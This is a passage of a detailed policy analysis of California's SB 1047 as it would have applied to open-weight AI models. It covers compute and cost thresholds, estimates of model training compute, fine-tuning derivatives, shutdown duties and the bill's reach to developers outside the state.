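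In a podcast interview published on 5 August, Frazier, Wiener and Patja (2024), *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047*, the law professor Kevin Frazier asked how a lab that published a model as capable as Llama 3.1 could give reasonable assurance that a bad actor abroad would not modify it and cause a critical harm. Wiener answered that he was not a technologist and that Frazier should ask an expert in testing. He gave red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) as an example and noted that Meta had publicly committed to safety testing. This left the question open, because tests can show a developer what its model can do, whereas Frazier was asking about people who would alter it later. When Frazier asked whether he would consider amending the bill if such assurance proved infeasible for some open models, Wiener said that he welcomed feedback. Ten days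 later he replaced "reasonable assurance" in the bill with "reasonable care".

On 11 August, before that change, Wiener replied to Representative Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He wrote that she had described the shutdown provision inaccurately, since a developer that had open-sourced a model was "no longer responsible for being able to shut down the model." By then the bill's text supported him. He did not address her main argument, about liability for other people's misuse. He said that developers had to take reasonable steps against any catastrophic capabilities they found, and that the largest companies had already made similar commitments to the White House and at a meeting in Seoul.

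### What the supporters found in the text

Supporters' simplest argument was that the bill covered only models above its size thresholds. In his July letter, Wiener pointed out that no publicly released model had reached 10^26 FLOP. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz was confident in *Guide to SB 1047*, the fullest independent defense of the bill, that this much computing would cost less than $100 million by January 2027. Coverage would then depend on the cost condition, which no agency could lower.

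The $10 million floor for fine-tuning further protected people who build on open models. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the mid-August changes also dealt with open models that had already gone through an unknown amount of fine-tuning before release, by making clear that a person had to reach the whole threshold alone. These provisions protected many thousands of users, but not the company that trains a covered model and wants to give it away. Mowshowitz read the bill as leaving that company responsible for versions made with fine-tuning costing less than the threshold.

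On shutdown, the supporters had the stronger argument from June onward, and the sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirmed that the duty did not reach other people's copies of released weights. Mowshowitz called this a special exemption for open models from a safety requirement that closed developers had to meet in full. He was not sure the exemption was wise, since nobody could turn off a dangerous open model in an emergency. Calvin noted that the August amendments also removed full shutdown and deletion from the court remedies named in the bill. This eased Andreessen Horowitz's worry about startups losing the models they had built on, though courts kept a general power to grant injunctions.

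The argument from reasonable care was that the bill wrote down a duty that California law already imposed on everyone. Wiener had said so in an open letter in May, when the bill still used another standard, and argued that SB 1047 would make the duty clearer to developers. He also called this area of law "new and unsettled". That uncertainty was a reason to want clearer rules, but it also gave open developers little to rely on.

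Mowshowitz put more weight on the August wording. He wrote that reasonable care did not require a developer to prove its model safe, prevent every harm, or take unreasonable precautions. He also read the standard as balancing costs against benefits. If he is right, a developer could defend a release by citing its benefits, a possibility Timothy B. Lee questioned. Whether courts would apply the standard this way to published weights depends more on negligence law than on the bill.

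Mowshowitz then told critics, "Either what you wanted to do was already illegal, or it remains legal." If publishing a particular model's weights was negligent, the developer could already be sued over any resulting harm, and if it was not negligent, the bill allowed it. The argument works against critics who thought the August text created a new standard of conduct, but it does not show that the bill would have changed nothing for open developers. Mowshowitz himself listed what the bill added, including public safety protocols, annual audits and the attorney general's standing to sue, and he expected these to make careless companies easier to catch.

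Supporters also responded to Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about official guidance. The sponsors described the state's safety guidance as voluntary, and Mowshowitz observed that developers only had to "consider" it. This answers the fear of binding rules for open source, but Jaikumar Ramaswamy had argued that a court might treat voluntary guidelines as evidence of what was reasonable. Neither the sponsors nor Mowshowitz showed that a court could not do so.

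The bill's causation provisions protected open developers more than most critics acknowledged. The bill excluded harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model had not caused or materially enabled. According to the sponsors' summary, judges would often ask whether the malicious person could have done the same harm anyway. In Calvin's example, a bad actor modifies a safe covered model until it is highly dangerous, but the original developer is not liable if that person could just as easily have made a dangerous model from scratch. This makes the California Chamber of Commerce's example of a stranger who fine-tunes a model on weapons data less alarming, provided that the stranger had an equally good starting point elsewhere.

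That proviso matters most at the frontier. A model slightly better than its free rivals adds little to what a malicious person could already do, so the causation rule protects its publisher well. A model far ahead of every other downloadable model has no close substitute, except perhaps a closed model whose safeguards someone has learned to evade, so its release is more likely to have made a harm possible. The bill also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find, but in the text that Mowshowitz quoted, the information had to be available from sources "other than a covered model or covered model derivative," so a developer could not have invoked this exclusion by showing that an earlier open-weight covered model gave out the same information.

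Wiener rejected proposals for licensing, an approach he told Lofgren that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended. In May he said he had also turned down automatic liability for damage and a right for any member of the public to sue. The sponsors said on their campaign site, in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that developers would assess their own models and would not need to wait for any agency's approval. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill's one outright prohibition applied only in extreme cases, where there was an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or massive economic damage.

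Self-assessment left the decision to publish with the developer, but no official could confirm in advance that the decision was lawful. Mowshowitz thought this trade-off was fair. He argued that companies that want the government to tell them when they are complying with the law are asking for approval before release. Lee and Ng complained about uncertainty, which a licensing system might have reduced, though open developers are unlikely to have preferred one.

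### The supporters' concession

Wiener never promised that every open release would remain possible. A heading in the open letter described open source as "largely protected", and he committed to protecting it "in the vast majority of cases" while dealing with the uncertainties of a new technology. In the August interview, he refused to exempt open models because, like other models, they could do harm as well as good. According to the sponsors' campaign site, a developer could open-source any covered model if it conducted safety tests and reasonably determined that the model lacked "specific, highly hazardous capabilities." Parts of that site predate the August amendments, and the final test was based on unreasonable risk instead of listed capabilities, but the sponsors still assumed that some models would fail.

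Mowshowitz was the most explicit. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," he told Lee, who quoted the remark in Understanding AI. In his guide, he agreed that the bill might stop a developer from publishing weights it would otherwise have released, if the model could enable a catastrophe in a way that other tools could not and the developer could find no way to publish the weights while taking reasonable care. He said that the developer should then wait until it had solved the problem. If open models suffered more than closed ones, he wrote, that would be exactly to the extent that they were more dangerous.

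Some of the bill's best-known supporters seem to have been moved by a similar worry. Wiener cited the endorsements of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in July as evidence that the risks deserved attention, but did not attribute a view on open weights to either of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig also supported the bill. Lessig has long advocated open source, but Wiener told Frazier that Lessig had raised concerns about Meta releasing its model globally. If Wiener reported him correctly, Lessig's support is poor evidence that the bill would have left such releases unrestricted.

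Mowshowitz thus accepted the critics' conditional claim, agreeing with Lee that Meta might have to keep some weights private. The two disagreed about whether this would happen and whether it would be bad. Lee thought strict rules were excessive for anything short of a threat to humanity's existence. Mowshowitz thought risks of mass casualties or $500 million in damage were enough to justify them, but he conceded that people who expected no such harms from future models had a good reason to oppose the bill.

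But the concession covers only models that are dangerous even after reasonable precautions, so it does not support the broader forecast that the bill would end open releases at the frontier. If a large model could not contribute much to a critical harm even with all its refusals removed, its developer could publish the weights after doing the required testing and paperwork. The AI Alliance objected early on that fine-tuning could add almost any capability, which would have made even this route doubtful if the original developer were liable for everything others taught the model. The August causation language limits that liability but does not remove it.

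Mowshowitz's inference that any release the bill stopped should have been stopped also assumes that the bill would stop only negligent releases. A company that listens to Lee's cautious lawyers may hold back a model whose release a court would have accepted, and the bill would then have deterred a release that it allowed. Mowshowitz could reply that developers face the same uncertainty under ordinary negligence law. That is true, so the critics' remaining case depends on how much uncertainty and exposure SB 1047 would have added.

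### One defense depends on the date

Supporters often made two defenses without separating them. The first was that no open model then in existence met the bill's threshold, so the bill could not be banning any. The second was that the bill's text allowed developers to publish the weights of even a covered model. In one paragraph of the May letter, Wiener denied that the bill banned open source, then added that its requirements applied only to models more powerful than any then available.

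The threshold defense was correct in 2024, and it was a good answer to people who worried about the Llama models already on their computers or thought that students and small startups would have to file safety protocols. But Lee, Ramaswamy and the free-market coalition were talking about later models. Developers have since trained some beyond 10^26 FLOP, and the defense does not cover those. The cost condition would not have exempted a company spending several hundred million dollars to match the best closed systems. In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, said that public bodies, philanthropies and coalitions of researchers might also train models that the bill would affect.

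The argument from the bill's text holds however much training compute grows. No clause of the enrolled bill made publishing weights unlawful in itself, for covered or uncovered models, so the claim of prohibition fails for both. But the text permitted less than Wiener's "Absolutely not" suggests, because release was always subject to reasonable care and to the ban on unreasonable risk. Although the wording of those conditions would have stayed the same, a developer who could meet them with one generation of open weights might not have been able to with the next.

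## Which models the bill would have covered

SB 1047 would have covered models based on the scale and cost of their training, regardless of what they could do or whether the developer published the weights. Based on public estimates, it would have covered far fewer of the open-weight models released since 2024 than critics predicted, though figures for some of the newest models are missing.

### The two conditions

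Under section 22602(e) of the enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model would have been covered only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and the computing cost more than $100 million. The developer would have made a reasonable estimate of that cost, using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training.

Wiener explained in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the first figure matched the one in President Biden's executive order on AI and excluded the models then on the market, which developers had already tested for highly hazardous capabilities.

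Under the cost condition, a company that owned its chips would have had to value the work as if it had rented them, so cheap hardware would not have exempted it. Because the condition used prices from the day training began, a model would have stayed covered no matter how cheap the same training later became, as the June coalition of free-market groups complained. The bill named no price index, so a developer that estimated its cost at $95 million would have risked the attorney general finding a higher average price.

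Only computing costs counted toward the $100 million threshold, which weakens Andreessen Horowitz's claim that startups would routinely exceed it. Much of a company's budget goes to staff, data and experiments, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that the run that produces the finished model is the smaller part of computing costs. A startup could therefore spend several hundred million dollars without training a covered model. The bill left some doubt, however, about whether trial runs counted toward the model they led to.

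### Who could move the thresholds

From 1 January 2027, the Government Operations Agency would have set the FLOP thresholds for new models and for fine-tuning, and it would have had to update them every year. The Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each change. If the agency missed the deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force until it acted.

The agency could not have changed the dollar amounts. From 2026, they would have changed only through annual increases tied to the California consumer price index, so lowering them would have required a new law. The legal blog Inside Global Tech gave the same interpretation.

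Mozilla had objected, correctly, that the bill's text did not oblige the state to relax the thresholds as AI proved safe. But the California Legislature limited the agency's discretion. The agency would have had to aim the definition at models posing a significant risk of critical harm, consider how much computing had gone into covered models identified as reasonably likely to cause such harm, and hear from the open-source community. An agency that kept harmless models under the bill year after year would have neglected these instructions, though a developer might have had trouble proving it in court.

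How much the agency could have widened the bill depends on what 10^26 FLOP costs.

### What 10^26 FLOP costs

A chip never trains a model at its full rated speed. Epoch AI's conversions from FLOP to dollars start with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the rating of Nvidia's H100 chip. If such a chip achieves 4 × 10^14 in practice, about 40% of the peak, then 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $139 million, and the model meets both conditions. Below about $1.44 an hour, the same training costs less than $100 million, and the model is not covered.

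The table repeats the sum at other prices for the same chip. These are worked examples, not market quotes.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | FLOP that $100 million buys | Condition that limits coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $208 million | 4.8 × 10^25 | FLOP |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | FLOP |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | Both |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | Dollars |
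| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 | Dollars |

Newer chips are faster but cost more to rent, so the hourly price alone doesn't show which condition sets the limit. The break-even price rises by $0.36 an hour for every 10^14 FLOP per second of useful speed. It is $2.88 an hour for a chip twice as fast as the one in the example and $5.76 for one four times as fast. If the faster chips of 2026 rent for less than their break-even prices, the dollar condition now sets the limit.

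That case is more likely, but the evidence for it is a trend, not a 2026 price. Timothy B. Lee's estimate of roughly $100 million in 2024 and Mowshowitz's forecast of a lower figure by January 2027 both support it.

Once the dollar condition sets the limit, the agency could remove some models from the bill by raising the FLOP figure but could add hardly any by lowering it, because a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP would cost less than $100 million anyway. If chips still cost $2 an hour, the agency could have widened the bill, but only down to about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Cheaper computing therefore let companies train larger models without being covered, contrary to Ramaswamy's fear, on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz, that the thresholds would cover more and more startups. Only companies whose spending on a single model kept growing past $100 million would have come under the bill.

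### Fine-tuned models

In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz also disputed Wiener's statement that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million, writing that it "applies to the fine-tuning of models, regardless of training costs."

Andreessen Horowitz was writing about the text of 3 July 2024, which LegiScan lists as the last version before the August amendments. According to Orrick's summary, the bill's definition that summer included covered models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The original model had to be a covered model, so it had to have cost more than $100 million. If the firm meant that a fine-tune could be covered whatever the original model cost, it was wrong.

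If it meant the cost of the fine-tuning itself, it was right, because the July text set no dollar floor for that. But the omission mattered less than it sounds. On the assumptions above, 3 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 21 million chip-hours and costs about $42 million at $2 an hour, so the $10 million floor added in August would have excluded a run of that size only if chip time fell below about 48 cents an hour. Mowshowitz presumed that 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cost less than $10 million by 2027, which would require prices to fall much more steeply than he forecast for 10^26.

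The $10 million floor mattered more as a limit on the agency. Without it, the agency could have lowered the compute threshold for fine-tuning after 2026 until ordinary users of open models counted as developers under the bill. Calvin stressed that no government agency could change the $10 million figure.

The bill's duties fell on the "developer", a term the enrolled text limited to whoever performed the initial training or did fine-tuning above the thresholds. Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, because the definition of a covered model derivative had no threshold for some kinds of modified copy. It was right about the definition, but a startup that connected a downloaded model to its own software would have made a derivative without becoming a developer, and the duties concerning that copy would have fallen on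 the original company.

The bill was less clear about heavy further training of a model that was not already covered. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 7 × 10^25 of its own. The total passes 10^26, but neither company used that much. The fine-tuning clause would not have applied, because the bill defined fine-tuning as further training of a covered model or its derivative. It is uncertain whether the general clause would have added the two amounts together. Calvin's point that a person had to reach the whole fine-tuning threshold alone suggests the sponsors would not have added them, but the text did not address this case.

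### Open-weight models since Llama 3.1

In July 2024, Wiener said that no public model had used 10^26 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model Meta released later that month, was consistent with his claim. Meta put its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A common rule of thumb, multiplying the model's 405 billion parameters by the roughly 15.6 trillion tokens it was trained on and by six, gives the same figure. At $2 a chip-hour, that is about $53 million of computing, so the model fell well short of both of the bill's conditions.

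Andreessen Horowitz's count of large models was less reliable. The firm listed GPT-4 as likely to exceed 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI now estimates that training it took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

At the growth rate the firm cited, an open successor to Llama 3.1 would have passed 10^26 FLOP in the spring of 2025. Most of the leading open models instead stayed below that level. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for several open and closed models, with Epoch's confidence label for each. The Llama figure is Meta's. The cost column applies the $2 example to every model, so the costs are useful for comparison but don't show what anyone paid.

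| Model | Release | Weights | Training FLOP | Confidence | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | $29 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | Open | 3.8 × 10^25 | Developer's figure | $53 million |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | $46 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | $694 million |
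| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | $92 million |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | $7 million |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | $6 million |
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu) | December 2025 | Open | 4.4 × 10^24 | Likely | $6 million |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | $8 million |
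| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | February 2026 | Open | No estimate | | |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 2026 | Open | No estimate | | |

The open models from late 2025 and January 2026 were trained with between a twenty-fourth and a seventeenth of the computing at which the bill's coverage began, and with much less than Llama 3.1 405B. Their estimated cost is also far below the bill's $100 million threshold, so the agency could not have covered them even by lowering the FLOP threshold to zero.

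These models are still capable, though. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance, Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 and Grok 4 scores 147.4, a difference well inside the margin of error. If the speculative estimate for Grok 4 is about right, it took about 86 times as much computing to train as Kimi K2.5. Grok 4 came out six months earlier, and later developers had better methods and other developers' models to learn from. But SB 1047 would have covered Grok 4 and not Kimi K2.5. It might not have covered GPT-5 either, which scores higher than both.

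The June coalition forecast, in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, that the bill would phase out open AI near the 2024 frontier. That could only have happened if better open models needed more computing, and since 2024 many of them have needed less. A version of GPT-4o from November 2024, then OpenAI's flagship general model, scores 129.4, almost 19 points below Kimi K2.5. Open developers could have gone far past the 2024 frontier without any duties under SB 1047. According to Epoch AI, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

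The newest models are the most uncertain cases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* reports that K3 performed close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two leading closed models, on the company's own benchmarks. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 104 billion of them on any one token. The article does not give K3's training compute. By the rule of thumb, counting only the active parameters, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP.

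That would be about ten times as much text as Llama 3.1 used. *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* (Tramel, 2026) gives 12 trillion tokens for DBRX, an open model that Databricks released in 2024. Training K3 on 40 trillion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This suggests K3 is below the threshold, but the rule leaves out training by trial and error after the main run, which can take a lot of computing. White House officials have also accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia hardware, so outsiders may be underestimating what it had. Moonshot had not publicly responded when the article appeared.

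The officials also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, that is, training K3 on Fable's outputs. If they are right, part of K3's ability comes from computing that Anthropic paid for, and SB 1047's definition would not have counted that computing.

The table has no estimate for GLM-5 or Kimi K2.6, and the training compute of the latest models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Mistral and Nvidia should also be treated as unknown. In 2024 the critics worried most about Meta's next open release, but according to Epoch AI, Meta offered its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, only through its own servers. None of the open models with an estimate comes near 10^26 FLOP, though an open model without one could have passed it.

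### Grok 3, the likeliest exception

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tends to publish the weights of older models once newer ones have replaced them. It did so with Grok-1 in 2024 and again in 2025 with the model it had offered the year before. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that Musk then promised Grok 3 in about six months. In February 2026, asked on X whether xAI would make Grok 3 openly available, he answered "Yes", according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). Whether xAI has in fact published the weights is unconfirmed.

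Grok 3 probably meets the bill's test. TechBriefly reports that it was trained on about 200,000 chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second each, they would perform 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. The article does not give the length of the run, and xAI may not have used every chip throughout, but a flagship model would normally train for longer than two weeks. The cost would have passed $100 million unless chip time already cost less than $1.44 an hour when training began.

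A release would then be the first clear case of an open-weight covered model. Coverage did not lapse with age, so xAI would have owed the full set of duties for a model more than a year old. By then its successor, Grok 4, was scoring no better than open models that the bill did not cover. Supporters could reply that an outdated model should pass an assessment easily, but the bill would still have required the paperwork for the less capable release.

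### Developers outside California

Most of the open models in the table come from Chinese companies, so it matters whether the bill could have applied to them if they had been large enough.

Wiener wrote in his July letter that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters, "the same way that California's data privacy laws work." He was replying to Y Combinator, which had claimed that companies outside California would escape the bill, giving those in the state a reason to leave. He repeated the point to Representative Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, adding that a company could avoid the bill's duties only by doing no business in the state.

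Andreessen Horowitz answered that nothing in the bill required a developer to do business in California, deal with Californians or have any other connection with the state. The firm was right, and the enrolled text did not change this. It defined a developer as a "person" who trains a covered model, and a person as an individual, company or other nongovernmental group, without mentioning California in either definition. The state's consumer privacy law, to which Wiener compared the bill, does include doing business in California in its definition of a regulated business.

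One of the listed harms was tied to California. The bill defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect "in the state", so a cyberattack on a power grid elsewhere would not obviously have counted as an attack on critical infrastructure. The clause on weapons causing mass casualties had no such limit.

The effect of this omission is unclear. Read literally, the bill covered every private developer in the world, but courts tend to presume that a state legislature means to regulate only conduct within its borders. Andreessen Horowitz relied on that presumption to argue that the bill would not regulate developers outside California, so companies could escape it by moving. In the same letter, it argued that the bill burdened trade between states so heavily that it violated the Constitution. Although a lawyer may well plead both arguments, a developer could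 not have relied on both being true, because a law that applies only within California burdens trade between states less.

A court might have used a test close to Wiener's rule, asking whether a developer had strong enough ties to California to justify applying the law. Or it might have looked at where the company trained the model or decided to publish it. The choice of test hardly mattered for Meta, which has its headquarters in the state, but it would have mattered a good deal to a company in Hangzhou or Paris that sells nothing to Californians and puts its weights on a public website. Wiener's letters did not address whether a free download counts as doing business.

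In the August letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. A hosted service can keep a model out of the state by turning away customers by location, but this is barely possible with open weights, because anyone who downloads them in Nevada can pass them to someone in California. On Wiener's reading, an open developer that wanted to stay outside the bill would have had to give up all its other business in the state.

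The bill's definition of a person may also have excluded some developers inside California. It ended with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that public bodies were not persons. This would have mattered for the publicly funded models that Fei-Fei Li and Yacine Jernite had in mind. A government laboratory that trained and published its own covered model would arguably have had no duties under the bill. A state university's status is less clear, but a private university such as Stanford would have been a person, like any company.

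## What a developer owed for copies it no longer controlled

The developer of an open-weight model that passed both thresholds would have had all the duties in the bill, and some of them extended to copies and modified versions on other people's computers. Only some clauses included the words "controlled by the developer," so what an open developer owed for a model it had released depended on the clause.

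### Which duties stopped at the developer's control

The enrolled text of SB 1047 distinguishes a covered model from a covered model derivative, and an unmodified copy counts as a derivative. Once a developer publishes its weights, every downloaded copy is therefore a derivative outside the developer's control. A duty that covers only derivatives the developer controls does not apply to those copies. The table lists the main duties in section 22603.

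| Duty | Subdivision | When | Limited to what the developer controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity protections | (a)(1) | Before training | Yes, for derivatives |
| Ability to carry out a full shutdown | (a)(2), with 22602(k) | Before training | Yes |
| Testing procedure covering derivatives and post-training modification | (a)(3)(C)–(E) | Before training | No |
| Senior staff responsible for compliance | (a)(4) | Before training | Yes, for derivatives |
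| Other appropriate measures against unreasonable risk | (a)(8) | Before training | No |
| Assessment of whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm | (b)(1) | Before use or release | Names only the covered model |
| Reasonable care over safeguards | (b)(3) | Before use or release | No |
| Reasonable care to make actions attributable | (b)(4) | Before use or release | No |
| No release at unreasonable risk | (c) | At release | No |
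| Review of the protocol and safeguards | (a)(6), (d) | Yearly | No |
| Independent audit | (e) | Yearly from 2026 | No |
| Statement of compliance | (f) | Yearly | Yes, for derivatives, but its contents cover all of them |
| Incident reports | (g) | Within 72 hours | Yes, for derivatives |

The limits mostly apply to a developer's duties to act on a copy, such as securing it or switching it off, and not to its duty to judge in advance what people might do with its model.

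Most of the duties that were not limited to copies under the developer's control also fell due before training or release, when the developer still held every copy. Under (b)(3), it had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place before making the model available, and it did not have to pursue copies afterwards. But those safeguards also had to address harm from derivatives, and other people make most derivatives of an open model after its release. Whether the developer of an open model could meet that duty depends on what reasonable care requires.

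Earlier versions of the bill required more of developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) prints the bill with its June deletions. One deleted clause required developers to put in place reasonable safeguards that prevent anyone from using the model to create a derivative that then causes a critical harm. Another required them to set reasonable terms for people who built derivatives.

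The ban in (c) applied if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or derivative "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm. The committee's June text said "can cause or enable", so the final version gave more weight to what was likely and less to what was possible. The ban also seems to depend on the risk at the time the developer makes the model available. If a developer published weights that looked safe, and a year later someone discovered a cheap way to adapt them for weapons work, the release was still lawful as long as the risk was reasonable on the day of release. Leaving the download page up would be harder to defend, because the developer would still be making the model available. The developer would probably have to take the page down, but would not have to recover copies already downloaded.

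The attribution duty in (b)(4) was awkward for open developers. Developers had to take reasonable care to ensure that the actions of a model and its derivatives, and any critical harms that resulted, could be traced to them. A company that hosts its model can keep logs, but one that publishes weights can at most build an identifying mark into the model's output, which users running their own copies can try to remove. The duty applied only "to the extent reasonably possible", and Mowshowitz read it as requiring much less than perfect attribution. Until the June amendments, developers also had to make harms attributable to "any user responsible", which would have been nearly impossible for a model that anonymous people can download.

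Incident reporting was easier. A developer had to tell the attorney general about events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including the theft or inadvertent release of weights and the failure of controls on modifying a model. The duty did not cover a downloaded copy whose safeguards a stranger had stripped, because that copy was a derivative outside the developer's control. A cautious lawyer might have advised a report anyway, because the duty also covered incidents "affecting the covered model", and a court might have counted a serious misuse of a copy as one. Reporting would have been a small burden, since the 72 hours began only when the developer learned of the incident or of facts that gave it good reason to believe one had occurred.

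### Whether the bill required a "kill switch"

The bill's opponents used the phrase "kill switch," but so did the Senate Judiciary Committee. Its *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the March version, lists the capability to enact "a full shutdown or a 'kill switch'" among the developer's duties.

Section 22602(k) of the enrolled text defines full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and stopping any covered model or covered model derivative that is "controlled by a developer". The objection fails on that wording, because the original developer does not control a downloaded copy and so did not need a means of stopping one. The developer had to have the shutdown capability before training began, when the only copies would be on machines it owned or rented, and it could comply by being able to stop those machines. The Assembly committee explained in June that developers could build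 the capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of the model itself.

The bill did not define "controlled", so some cases were borderline. A cloud company might host an open model under a contract that lets the developer withdraw it, or a license might let the developer end a user's rights. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener described the test as whether the model was in the developer's possession, and the sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* treats copies "used by other people" as uncontrolled. Both suggest that a legal right over a copy would not have been enough to count as control. If a court decided that a contract with a cloud company did count, the developer could have met the duty by withdrawing the model under that contract.

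The objection was much stronger against the early texts, in which the shutdown duty applied to copies on other people's computers. The bill as introduced exempted a developer from the duty only if it could make a positive safety determination, so nobody could lawfully have published the weights of a covered model without one. Until June, the bill's wording required developers to shut down released copies, so the AI Alliance was right to complain in May, although Wiener later wrote that the bill had never required this.

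The California Legislature's 5 June version resolved most of the complaint because it excluded models obtained on standard license terms, including ordinary downloads. The objection still applied when a company ran a model on a rented cluster under a license it had negotiated, since the original developer might have had no way to stop that copy.

The committee's rewrite later in June left a smaller gap. As the European Audiovisual Observatory summarized that version, a full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model", or all derivatives controlled by a developer. The second item was not limited to models the developer controlled. Jaikumar Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz was therefore right about the wording, though the committee had said it was excluding derivatives outside the developer's control. The mid-August text that Mowshowitz quoted added "controlled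 by a developer" to the second item. Wiener had assured Lofgren on 11 August that the bill was "clear" on the point, but that became fully true only with this change.

The mid-August text also tightened the definition of "full shutdown" by replacing "any of the following" with "all of the following". Under the older wording, a developer that could halt only its training run might have claimed it was capable of a full shutdown.

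One shutdown duty did extend to downloaded models, but it fell on the companies that rent out computers. Under section 22604(a)(6), when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator of the cluster had to be able to shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models. A startup running an open model on that scale would have depended on an operator that could shut it down, but this would have been true without the bill, since any cloud company can turn off its own machines. The bill did not specify when an operator had to use the capability.

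Legislators later considered a weaker rule. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, an analysis of Wiener's next frontier AI bill, describes an amendment that would require developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. Unlike SB 1047, the amendment would not require them to have that ability.

### Fine-tuned copies and a drafting error

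Until June 2024, most of the bill's duties did not apply to what it then called "derivative models". The Assembly committee pointed out that a developer could copy its own model onto other hardware and claim the copy was exempt. The committee closed this loophole by making developers responsible for covered models and covered model derivatives. As a result, duties throughout the list now referred to derivatives, including those made by other people.

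The committee also had to decide how much fine-tuning turned somebody else's model into a new one. Under the introduced bill, a modified copy remained a derivative however much it was fine-tuned. The 5 June version set the limit at 25 percent of the computing used to train the original. The committee replaced that with a fixed 3 × 10^25 FLOP, almost a third of the computing used to train the smallest covered model. Above that figure, whoever did the fine-tuning became responsible for the model. Below it, the committee wrote that the original developer was responsible for "guaranteeing the safety" of the model, but admitted, "It is not clear that this is possible." The fixed figure reduced the original developer's responsibility for larger models. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the developer was responsible only until fine-tuning reached 3 percent of the original computing, instead of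 25 percent.

Wiener's August amendments added the $10 million floor for fine-tuners and also put the cost condition into the definition of a derivative, where it has the opposite effect. Section 22602(f)(3) covers a copy that someone has fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $5,000 is not a derivative under that clause. According to the law firm Foley's summary, the early summer version had only the FLOP limit.

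The grid shows who would have been responsible for a fine-tuned copy, leaving aside the clauses on other kinds of modification.

| Cost of the fine-tuning | Below 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Above 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More than $10 million | Derivative: original developer | New covered model: fine-tuner |
| $10 million or less | Literal reading: nobody. Mowshowitz: original developer | Literal reading: nobody. Mowshowitz: original developer |

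Almost all fine-tuning of open models, including fine-tuning that removes refusals, belongs in the lower left cell. The lower right cell would be empty unless chip time became very cheap. Deleting the misplaced cost condition would have fixed only the left cell, since a derivative under this clause could not exceed 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The sponsors' summary defined a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model, which avoided the problem. Under that definition, only the original developer has duties, as Mowshowitz also assumed, because people who fine-tuned cheaply had no obligations.

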